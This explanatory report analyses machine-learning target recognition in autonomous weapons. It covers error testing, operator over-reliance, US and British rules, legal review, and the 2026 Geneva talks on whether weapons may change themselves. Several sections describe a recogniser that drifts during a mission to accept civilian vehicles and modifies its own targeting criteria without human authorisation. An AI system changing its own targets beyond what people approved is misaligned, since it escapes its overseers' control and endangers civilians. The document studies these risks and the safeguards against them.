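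Time pressure also reduced screeners' accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Most of the additional errors were missed items rather than false alarms. If weapon operators reacted similarly, haste would cause more missed targets than false engagements. An automated aid didn't help the screeners, who were 86.3 per cent accurate with it and 88.3 per cent without.

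A person who confirms targets also has to disagree with the software when it is wrong. In the simulations of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified figures as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's randomly generated opinion. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both experiments. They were less willing to change their minds about a civilian than about an enemy, so the advice led them to spare someone more readily than to kill.

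Over-reliance was rarer among medical professionals examining tissue images. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to worsen its effect on performance.

Military training may reduce over-reliance on algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less often than the public did. The experiment cannot show that training caused the difference, and answering a survey for a small course bonus is very different from defending a ship.

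Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people make more errors of over-reliance with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. As a recogniser improves, the operator confirming its targets may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

People can also overrule software that is right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

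### Singapore's air-defence objection

Governments disagreed about human intervention when the Group of Governmental Experts met from 31 August to 4 September 2026. One proposed phrase would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Singapore's delegate replied with the hypothetical example of an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, and said that a person was unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time.

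Singapore gave no speeds or distances. The calculation above supports its objection for very fast missiles and for several arriving at once, but less so for a single missile at 300 metres a second.

Letting an operator veto a shot can take less time than requiring the operator to confirm each target. A weapon that needs confirmation does not fire until the operator approves the target, while one subject only to a veto fires unless the operator stops it in time. A veto adds no delay, so it suits a ship's gun, but the gun will fire at an incoming missile if the operator is still deciding when the missile comes into range. An army that relies on a veto against fast threats is therefore in practice relying on its limits on area and target type, because the operator may not have time to intervene.

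The time taken to decide matters little against ground vehicles. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres in 6 seconds, and a circling drone can easily keep it in view. A working video link is harder to ensure, and the need for one limits where a weapon that requires confirmation can operate. Terminal guidance eases this requirement but doesn't remove it, because the pilot still needs the picture to mark the target.

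### The same search area under each limit

The table compares outcomes in the hypothetical area with 2,020 objects. It assumes that there are enough munitions to strike everything selected, that the vehicles are evenly mixed, and that a person judges 90 per cent of the selected objects correctly, roughly the accuracy of the unhurried luggage screeners. Each pair of numbers shows how many military vehicles were struck, then how many other objects.

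| Limit | Clear weather | After the snow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18 and 20 | 12 and 60 | None |
| Stricter threshold | 14 and 2 | 8 and 20 | Missed targets |
| Half the area | 9 and 10 | 6 and 30 | Reach |
| At most ten strikes | 5 and 5 | 2 and 8 | Reach |
| Only where nine tenths of the other objects have gone | 18 and 2 | 12 and 6 | Reach |
| A person confirms each target | 16 and 2 | 11 and 6 | Speed, and a video link |

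In clear weather, the stricter threshold seems worthwhile because it avoids nearly all the false engagements, gives up only four targets, and takes no extra time. But its result after the snow depends on an assumption about how the scores would shift, and a commander couldn't have calculated that result beforehand. With the limit of ten strikes, the commander knows in advance that there will be at most ten false engagements in any weather, but has to give up most of the targets.

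With confirmation, the weapons miss two fewer military vehicles than with the threshold. The person has to judge 38 objects in clear weather, which takes nearly four minutes at 6 seconds each, and 72 after the snow. If the person approved half of them without looking, the weapons would strike about 17 military vehicles and 11 other objects in clear weather, and most of the protection would be lost even though a person had formally approved every strike.

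The effect of these limits depends on the weapon's task. A ship's gun loses little from being restricted to a small area and a short list of targets, because it only has to protect the ship, but it must decide quickly and miss few incoming missiles. For a drone hunting vehicles far behind the front, a small area may defeat the purpose of the mission, while missing a few trucks matters much less than missing a few missiles would for the ship.

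Armies can also combine limits. In clear weather, with the stricter threshold and a person confirming each target, the weapons would strike about 13 military vehicles and, on average, 0.2 other objects. This estimate assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's. But a tractor that resembles a rocket launcher closely enough to pass the stricter threshold may well also fool a person looking at the same picture.

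## Testing and legal review of a weapon that changes

A commander choosing between these limits needs to know how often the recogniser makes mistakes. The error rates in the examples so far are invented, but an army that buys a real weapon has to measure how often it errs, and the army's lawyers have to decide whether the results are good enough. Both jobs are harder if the software changes after the tests.

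### What a clean test record proves

A recogniser that correctly rejects all 3,000 non-targets in a test may still make rare errors. If it wrongly accepts a share *p* of such objects, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 correct rejections in a row is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When a test produces no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

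| Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

In the hypothetical area with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 other objects, the recogniser needed a false acceptance rate of no more than 0.1 per cent for nine in ten of its selections to be right. 3,000 trials without a false acceptance are only just enough to support that figure.

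Trials count separately only if they are independent. Fifty frames of one tractor from one video are not fifty trials, because a recogniser that rejects the first frame will probably reject the others too. Suppose the 3,000 images show only 60 vehicles, and the recogniser gets each vehicle's images either all right or all wrong. The test then amounts to 60 trials, and the upper limit is about 5 per cent.

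The result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 images show snow, the upper limit for snow alone is 1 per cent, ten times the overall figure. If none show smoke, the test sets no limit for smoke. Even if testers draw a fair sample of conditions, the enemy can change the mix in combat by exploiting those in which the recogniser fails, such as tyres on aircraft wings.

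### Whether error rates carry over to a changed weapon

A weapon that learns after activation soon stops running the version that passed the test. When the changed version gets an object wrong, either the tested version would have got it wrong too, or the two versions disagree about it. For any given set of objects, this means that:

error rate of the changed version ≤ error rate of the tested version + share of objects on which they disagree

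If the tested version wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of non-targets, and learning has changed its answers on 2 per cent of them, the updated version could wrongly accept up to 2.1 per cent. In a search area with 2,000 non-targets, it could make up to 42 wrong selections instead of 2. Engineers can measure the disagreement without correct labels by running both versions on the same images, but they can't determine from this which version is right. Keeping the disagreement tiny wouldn't solve the problem, because learning that almost never changed an answer would be of little use.

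The calculation assumes that the tested version still has its old error rate, which it may not if conditions have changed.

Testers could instead treat each whole mission as one trial. In each trial, they would launch a fresh copy of the weapon, let it learn for the full half hour, and record whether it made a false engagement. After 3,000 missions without one, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one mission in a thousand leads to a false engagement. This partly answers the objection that nobody can test a version that doesn't exist yet, because the trials test the learning process rather than any single version.

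Such trials would be expensive, because 3,000 half-hour missions take 1,500 hours. Shorter missions could miss a late collapse in performance like the one in the long tests of Tent. The testers would also have to vary the order in which vehicles appear, because order made the difference between no errors and twenty in the toy case. They would have to do much of this in simulation.

A different design would preserve part of the original test result. The weapon could carry both the frozen recogniser and a learning copy, and fire only if both accept the object. Whatever the copy learns, the weapon can't fire at anything the frozen recogniser rejects, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed the frozen recogniser's in the same conditions.

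After the snow, the frozen recogniser selects 12 military vehicles and 60 other objects in the search area. A copy that learned to recognise snow-covered tractors could remove many of the 60, but it could not recover the 8 military vehicles that the frozen recogniser misses. If it learned badly, the weapon would also miss some of the 12 military vehicles that the frozen recogniser selects. All the uncertainty from learning would then be about missed targets. The design would therefore suit a drone hunting trucks better than a ship's gun.

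### Regression tests, simulation, proofs and monitoring

Engineers at a base run a regression test when they check a retrained model on old images to see what it can no longer recognize. The stored tests should cover more than target recognition because the same perception software may also guide a weapon's navigation, as Kwik and Van Engers note.

A regression test can't reveal failures in situations that the stored set leaves out. It also becomes less informative if engineers keep training new versions until one passes. A recogniser that wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of non-targets has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 trials without an error. If engineers try twenty such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The version that passes therefore needs another test on new images. An army that retrains every two weeks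 and uses 3,000 new images each time would need 78,000 a year.

Simulation allows far more trials. A million simulated encounters without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.0003 per cent, but only in the simulation. If one real encounter in a hundred involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a new camouflage pattern, the real error rate could still be about 1 per cent. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for ruling them out.

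With formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested. They might prove that a drone's software never permits a strike outside the chosen square, provided the position reading is correct. For a recogniser, they can sometimes prove that no small change in pixel brightness in a particular image would push the score above the engagement threshold. But they can't prove that a weapon will never strike an ambulance, because nobody can write a precise rule for recognising one, just as programmers can't write one for tanks.

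A proof about a network's outputs also holds only for the weights that the engineers examined. But a proof that the weapon fires only when both the frozen recogniser and the learning copy accept an object would still hold however much the copy changed.

Monitoring in use can catch problems that all these methods missed, but often only after the weapon has hit the wrong object. It is slow to detect a change in a low error rate. If false engagements rise from 1 to 3 in every 100 strikes, a unit that makes 50 strikes still has a more than 20% chance of seeing none. Monitoring also depends on someone observing what each weapon hit.

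### American and British rules on changed systems

The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre (2023) annotates the full text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the group that drafted the original directive.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Before the Defense Department revised its directive in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* urged it to define how this review would handle retrained models. The revised directive requires both approvals again if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially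 differ" from those already approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier review.

The directive leaves officials to judge what counts as a substantial change. A recogniser retrained to identify a new class of vehicle as a target would presumably need new approval. It is less clear whether retraining for zebra-striped trucks would need it, since the targets are the same but the stripes are a new countermeasure.

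Smaller changes require testing but not senior approval. After a weapon completes its initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate verification and testing, as directed by the Pentagon's operational test office, to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers must also examine each new or revised operating state, such as searching, tracking or diving.

The directive neither bans learning after activation nor has a separate rule for it. When the toy weapon's boundary moved from 5 to 3.7, its modes stayed the same, so someone looking only for new modes might not notice the change. The broader rule on "any further changes" would seem to cover it. But if that rule applied to every update, the weapon would have to stop and wait for a test each time it learned something.

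Retraining between missions fits the directive much better. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms using new data. A system must also be in place before fielding to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. All autonomous weapons under the directive must keep their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or request more input from the operator.

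The directive's 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no number of trials could rule out failure. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for "sufficient confidence" or "acceptable levels", though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

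The main exemption from the senior approvals is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a significant loophole. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

It is hard to tell how much difference the approvals have made. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

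The rules may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text appears to be public. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (Gallego, 2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing.

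Even if the rules stay the same, the Pentagon may find it harder to carry out the tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the operational test office had made large cuts to its civilian staff, including the people who assess individual weapon programmes. It warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued. Eisner (2026) reported in October, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that a congressional watchdog had found that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Some of the projects involved target recognition and countering camouflage.

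Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not just in weapons. It directs project teams on how to apply five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, reliability, calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance, particularly as it learns or moves to new contexts. British policy therefore allows for software that learns, but regular testing suits a model that changes between missions better than one that changes during a half-hour flight.

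### When a software change needs a new legal review

Testing provides evidence for legal review. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, must check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

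Lawyers differ on whether a change in a weapon's use or a change in the weapon itself should trigger a new review. William Boothby, a retired deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a reviewer examines a weapon in the circumstances in which the state intends to use it. If those circumstances or the manner of use change, the state needs further legal advice. In the ICRC's view, a state has to conduct a new review whenever a modification alters the weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

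Suppose a state always intended to use a drone in winter and retrains its recogniser on pictures of snow. The intended use is the same, so Boothby's rule would not in itself call for further advice. The ICRC's rule probably would, because the drone now selects different objects. Nearly all useful retraining changes which objects a weapon selects, so the ICRC's rule, read literally, would require an army that retrains every two weeks to carry out 26 reviews a year.

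A state could make legal review of a changing weapon manageable by having its lawyers approve a range of versions in advance. They would specify the permitted targets and places, the highest acceptable error rates and the tests for each new version. Testers would then check every retrained model and send it back to the lawyers only if it fell outside that range. The American rule works somewhat like this, since it calls for a new senior review when changes go beyond the scope of the earlier one. Boothby suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, and testers could apply these too. Protected objects such as ambulances would need separate thresholds.

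For a weapon that learns after activation, lawyers would have to approve every version it might become during a mission. They could reasonably do this only if the design limited the changes, for example by requiring that a frozen recogniser also accept each target.

Boothby also asks whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how the software reached its answers. The software may have been right for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later lead to a disaster. Shaya's experiments show that this concern is practical: a network could identify most of the military vehicles in one collection from the background alone. Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to require more of it where a failure would do more harm. Kwik and Van Engers are stricter. They conclude that fully opaque AI is inconsistent with states' legal obligations, but accept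 that states will have to balance transparency against performance.

### The Red Cross argument and the reply to it

The ICRC bases its objection to learning after activation on the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. An army can't use such a weapon lawfully even in the circumstances it was designed for. A commander can violate the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks even with a lawful weapon, for example by activating it against troop carriers in a place where similar civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

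The argument has four steps:

1. The law forbids weapons that the user can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user can't limit as the law requires.
2. To direct an autonomous weapon and limit its effects, the user must be able to understand, predict and explain what it will do. Using it without this ability is "tantamount to blind firing".
3. If machine learning changes how the weapon functions after an attack has begun, it may use force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee.
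4. The user therefore can't direct the weapon or limit its effects, so it is likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so the user has to make the legal assessment before activation. If the weapon learns after that, the recogniser that selects the target is no longer the version the user assessed.

The third step is the weakest, because a weapon can change in ways that its user can foresee. The toy weapon with the moving boundary supports the ICRC's argument, since nobody could know in advance which civilian trucks it would start to accept. The design with two recognisers supports it much less, because learning can only make that weapon hold fire more often.

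Defenders of learning weapons can also reply that the law requires reasonable anticipation, not certainty. The ICRC writes that users must account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and must be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack won't be indiscriminate. Ordinary weapons are also predictable only on average. Gunners describe a gun's accuracy by the radius around the aim point within which half the shells land. If that radius is 50 metres and the shells scatter in a bell-shaped pattern, about 94 per cent land within 100 metres and 99.8 per cent within 150. Artillery is lawful even though gunners can't say where the next shell will land.

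Weapons in a swarm coordinate with one another and may behave in ways that no single member would. The ICRC says that predictions about complex swarms would have to rest on probabilities tied to the expected surroundings, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. Directly after this passage, it concludes that such machine-learning weapons would likely be indiscriminate.

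There are good reasons to trust probabilities more for shells than for a learning weapon. Most stray shells land near the aim point, so a commander can check that area for civilians. A learning weapon's recognition errors depend on what resembles a target, so it can engage the wrong object anywhere within the permitted area. Shells also scatter in battle much as they did in tests, once gunners have allowed for wind and temperature, because a gun doesn't adjust itself to its surroundings.

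Guns also change with use. As a barrel wears, its shells leave more slowly and fall short, but the gun remains predictable because crews can measure the wear and correct their aim. Change after activation therefore doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate if testers have established how far the change can go and how it affects the error rate.

If a recogniser no longer learns after testing and is used in familiar conditions, trials predict its error rates in the field about as well as they do for shells. If it keeps learning, trials predict its error rates only if they covered whole missions like the real ones, or if the design limits what learning can change. No tests of this kind on a weapon appear to be public. Without them, the ICRC's argument is convincing against open-ended learning, but it doesn't justify treating tightly limited learning the same way.

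The law can also support using a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, including in their choice of weapon. The ICRC argues from this duty that an army may have to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene rather than an autonomous one. If trials showed that a learning weapon struck fewer civilian vehicles after snowfall than one whose software stayed fixed, the same duty could require the army to use the learning weapon.

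## How governments weigh predictability against performance

In Geneva, whether a weapon may change itself during an attack depended on the wording of a few clauses. In 2023, states asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The result could become a treaty or remain a list of recommendations. The Group worked by consensus, so a single state could block a sentence. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised the draft, known as the rolling text, between rounds of talks.

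### The December 2025 clause on learning

Under the 18 December version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", explicitly including changes made through real-time machine learning. Because the clause uses "should", it would have been a recommendation even if states had adopted it in a treaty.

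The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but a nearby clause lists limits that people can set on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The table shows how the clause applies to the loitering munition that may attack only armoured vehicles, inside a five-kilometre square, for thirty minutes.

| What the drone does without asking anyone | Under the December clause |
|---|---|
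| Searches for two hours instead of thirty minutes | Not allowed |
| Adds supply trucks to its list of targets | Not allowed |
| Strays 20 metres outside the square while turning | Probably allowed, because the change is small |
| Plans a new route inside the square | Allowed, because no parameter changes |
| Recalculates its network's normalisation in fog | Probably allowed |
| Learns a new boundary between military and civilian vehicles | Unclear |

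Retraining between missions would be unaffected, since people carry it out.

The last row matters most for predictability. In the toy case, ten unfamiliar trucks lowered the weapon's boundary, so it accepted more civilian vehicles as targets. The list of permitted targets still consisted of military vehicles, so on a narrow reading no mission parameter had changed, but on a broader reading the target profile is itself a parameter and the weapon had changed it. The clause is much better suited to preventing a drone from extending its own mission than to preventing drift in its recogniser.

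Other parts of the December draft would have covered that drift. One prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires in the circumstances. Another called for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A state that followed both could hardly have fielded the toy weapon, even if it read the learning clause narrowly.

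### Objections to "significantly"

The chair presented the draft to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the convention, in an online meeting on 28 January 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports some concern about the machine-learning clause, including the word "significantly". A few participants also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each change.

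Acheson does not give the objectors' reasoning in detail, but the word has two problems. First, small changes add up. No single truck moved the toy weapon's boundary by more than 0.2, which a state could call insignificant, but together the ten moved it by 1.3. Second, a change that looks small inside the software can alter dozens of target decisions in a single search area.

Without a qualifier such as "significant", though, the clause would have ruled out trivial adjustments, such as the 20-metre overshoot. Defining "significant" by the effect on targets would have dealt with both problems better than deleting the word. The draft's clause on reviewing modifications already took this approach, but it left open who decides when an effect is large enough.

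By June, the chair had extended the clause to cover a weapon's target parameters as well as its mission parameters, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. A person had to execute or authorise any substantial change to either. Adding target parameters made it harder to argue that a drifting recogniser fell outside the clause, although the clause still applied only to substantial changes.

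### Pakistan, Russia and Turkey on predictability

The December draft did not use the word "predictability", though it asked states to ensure that users can adequately anticipate a weapon's effects. Some participants in the January meeting wanted previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability restored, and the chair later reinstated it. In August he also suggested removing "adequately", so that states would have to ensure their weapons were predictable and reliable without qualification.

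The Group spent part of its last week arguing over this paragraph, 40(c). The United Nations transcribes the talks with automatic speech recognition, so quotations from them may differ slightly from the official record.

Pakistan's delegate made the most complete case for the requirement. Another paragraph asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with the law. They can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and the determination is meaningful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). To hold someone accountable afterwards, investigators also need to trace what the weapon did (traceability) and explain why (explainability). In the delegate's view, nobody can judge a weapon's likely effects without these four properties.

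Russia's delegate objected that concepts such as predictability were unclear, saying "we still do not understand exactly what they mean". Russia offered to help define them but would not accept a text that merely mentioned them. India and Israel raised similar doubts, according to Hankyoreh 21. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied with proposed definitions, including one of predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.

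That definition is close to the ones researchers already use, so the lack of a definition was fixable. Even with a definition, states would still have faced the harder problem of deciding how predictable a weapon has to be. Two recognisers with false acceptance rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent can both be predictable in the Nottingham sense if testers know the rates.

Turkey's delegate said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Read literally, the text would require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, even one operated by a person. Turkey asked the chair to restore the word "adequately" or use a phrase such as "to the extent feasible", and said that Norway, France and Singapore had proposed something similar in informal talks.

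Pakistan's delegate answered that weapons had to be predictable, though nobody was seeking absolute predictability, which both sides agreed was unattainable. The two positions were closer than they seemed, because Pakistan needed enough predictability for a commander to make a legal judgement, and "adequately predictable" could have meant that. The chair's attempt to remove an ambiguous word may have made the paragraph harder to keep.

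The United Arab Emirates took a middle position. Its delegate supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability but did not want to make them absolute technical requirements while states had no agreed definitions. Other delegations, not named in a machine-generated United Nations excerpt, called predictability and reliability prerequisites. Italy defended traceability and explainability as practical safeguards that help people find biases in a weapon and prevent unintended engagements.

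### American objections to new prohibitions

The American delegate accepted that users should anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, but opposed a separate ban on weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate objected to "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions". In the American view, a general rule that autonomous weapons must comply with the law already covered such weapons.

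Israel's delegate went further and wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. According to 한겨레21's summary of the argument, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. Austria's delegate was baffled by the objections, because the clause had long been in the draft without anyone objecting and, in Austria's view, fully reflected existing law.

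The American argument is weak on one point, because a prohibition that only repeated existing law would have placed no new legal obligations on the United States. Austria would have benefited from the prohibition because it would have settled how existing law applies to weapons that learn. The Red Cross holds that the law already requires users to be able to predict what an autonomous weapon will do, but the Israeli statement shows that not all governments agree. A state that rejects the Red Cross's interpretation has good reason to resist a clause that would confirm it.

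The United States also objected to an abstract duty to understand a weapon, saying that no such norm exists. It proposed that states should, as appropriate, test a weapon's reliability, including in simulations, to ensure that people can understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it lawfully. The proposal would have kept reliability and dropped predictability, explainability and traceability.

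A third American proposal concerned retraining. The draft called for a review of modifications that affected how a weapon selects or engages targets, but the United States wanted to review only those that could make all uses of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. An army that retrains its target-recognition software on pictures of snow every two weeks would seldom have needed a review under that test. Pakistan supported the chair's broader wording and argued that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind. The Emirati delegate wanted to keep a test of "substantial" impact so that minor changes would not automatically trigger reviews. A delegation in another United Nations excerpt shared concerns that Belgium and others had raised about that word.

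The United States' domestic rules are in some ways stricter than those it would accept in Geneva, because the Pentagon's directive requires appropriate testing after any change to a weapon that has passed its initial operational tests. These positions are consistent because a government can revise or waive its own directive, as the White House's order to update this one shows, but would need other states' agreement to change an international rule.

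### Control through design and planning

Britain and Israel argued that people can control a weapon without supervising it while it operates. Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Other controls are built into the weapon or apply to how, and in what environment, armed forces use it. According to the United Nations transcript, she warned that focusing on "specific responsibility at a single point in the lifecycle" would leave out important forms of control.

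Testing and legal review before deployment suit a frozen model well, because the version that engineers tested and lawyers reviewed is the one that selects the target. They are much less suited to a recogniser that learns in flight, because it can change after the review.

Israel's delegate listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate as ways to exercise human judgement without continuous supervision. He also made the most direct case in the talks for letting weapons modify themselves. The chair's text allowed certain modifications only if a human executed or authorised them. Israel proposed forbidding them only "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law). It argued that lawful updates may happen within legal and technical limits set beforehand, without real-time human involvement.

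The chair's wording requires someone to approve a change before it takes effect, whereas Israel's allows any change that turns out to be lawful, which often nobody can know until the weapon has struck something. For example, the toy weapon could lower its boundary during flight and comply with Israel's wording until it hit a civilian truck.

Israel's concern is reasonable if "authorized by a human" means that someone must approve each update as it happens, because no one could do so for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a person could authorise a bounded set of changes before launch. For example, a commander might approve a weapon that keeps learning but can attack a target only if a frozen recogniser, which no longer learns, also identifies it as valid. Wording that explicitly allowed advance approval of tested limits would have met most of Israel's objection and still ruled out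 open-ended learning.

Norway accepted that control can be indirect but denied that a decision before activation is always enough. Its delegate argued that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change, and that people must be able to apply the result to the weapon. Singapore had already used its air-defence example to object to similar wording from Ireland. Norway answered that such wording required only the ability to act on a judgement whenever the law requires one, not constant direct control. Singapore also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, since the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction.

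Norway suggested limiting how many engagements a weapon can carry out before someone has to authorise it again. This limit would not require a radio link during the attack. Nigeria and the Red Cross supported an explicit reference to such a limit. Israel, South Korea and the United States regarded the whole list of control measures as tools for particular circumstances, not as requirements for every weapon.

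States even disagreed over word order. The draft had long used "human judgement and control", which Israel thought would suggest ongoing human control of the weapon. The chair proposed "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. Pakistan objected that a reader could then conclude that a machine may control itself.

### Chinese and French criteria

In working papers for the Geneva talks, China and France have described weapons that change themselves, but both did so as part of defining what they consider unacceptable.

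China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gives unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They evolve, which means that they learn by interacting with their surroundings and expand their functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

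The fifth tests predictability as much as learning, because it depends on what people expected. A recogniser that adjusts to snow within tested limits would pass, while the toy weapon would probably fail.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, and almost no weapon does. A drone that learns freely in flight would fall outside the category if an operator could switch it off. Armies have little reason to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop, so China would give up very little by renouncing one. If any single characteristic were enough, the evolution criterion would restrict learning more than the December clause did, but the first criterion would also rule out nearly every weapon.

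France has said it will not develop or use fully autonomous weapons, but it would allow partially autonomous ones. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that acts outside any human chain of command. Such a weapon sets its own objectives, or changes the framework of its mission or its initial programming, including its rules of operation and engagement, without human validation.

This definition addresses the problem of learning more directly than China's, because it covers rules for engaging targets as well as the limits of a mission. It would plausibly cover a weapon that changes its own criteria for what counts as military. But a French commander might argue that a weapon launched under orders, inside a set area, is still in the chain of command and therefore only partially autonomous. The human validation could also happen before launch, as in the dispute over Israel's wording.

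The Chinese and French criteria both allow the weapons that armies are now buying. These weapons use models that stay fixed during a mission and that engineers retrain between missions, so the models do not evolve in China's sense. People also validate each version, as France requires.

### The report of 4 September 2026

Hours before the Group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate put on the record several interpretations, including that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey gave self-protection and navigation as examples, so a drone could dodge an interceptor or choose a new route without further human approval. Those uses are harmless enough, but the same reading could also cover a weapon that kept changing how it recognises targets while staying within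 its permitted area, time and list of targets.

Accounts conflict on whether the final report kept the clause on target and mission parameters. 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the report, which became public on 14 September, and lists the clause among the deletions. Turkey's statement implies that a similar paragraph was still there that afternoon. The paragraph on legal reviews had moved from number 39 to 37 by then, so paragraph 36 was probably the old paragraph 38, the list of control measures that had included the clause. Delegates could have removed the clause in the final evening session, or softened it so much that the magazine no longer counted it. Either way, the report is weak evidence that states have agreed to restrict learning after activation.

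The fate of the other provisions is clearer. The table compares the December draft with the final report, relying on 한겨레21 for the deletions.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Deleted |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission parameters | None that are significant without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
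| Modifications that affect target selection | Review if the impact is significant | Deleted |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits to set | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent, then added by June | None of the four terms appears |
| Role of people | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

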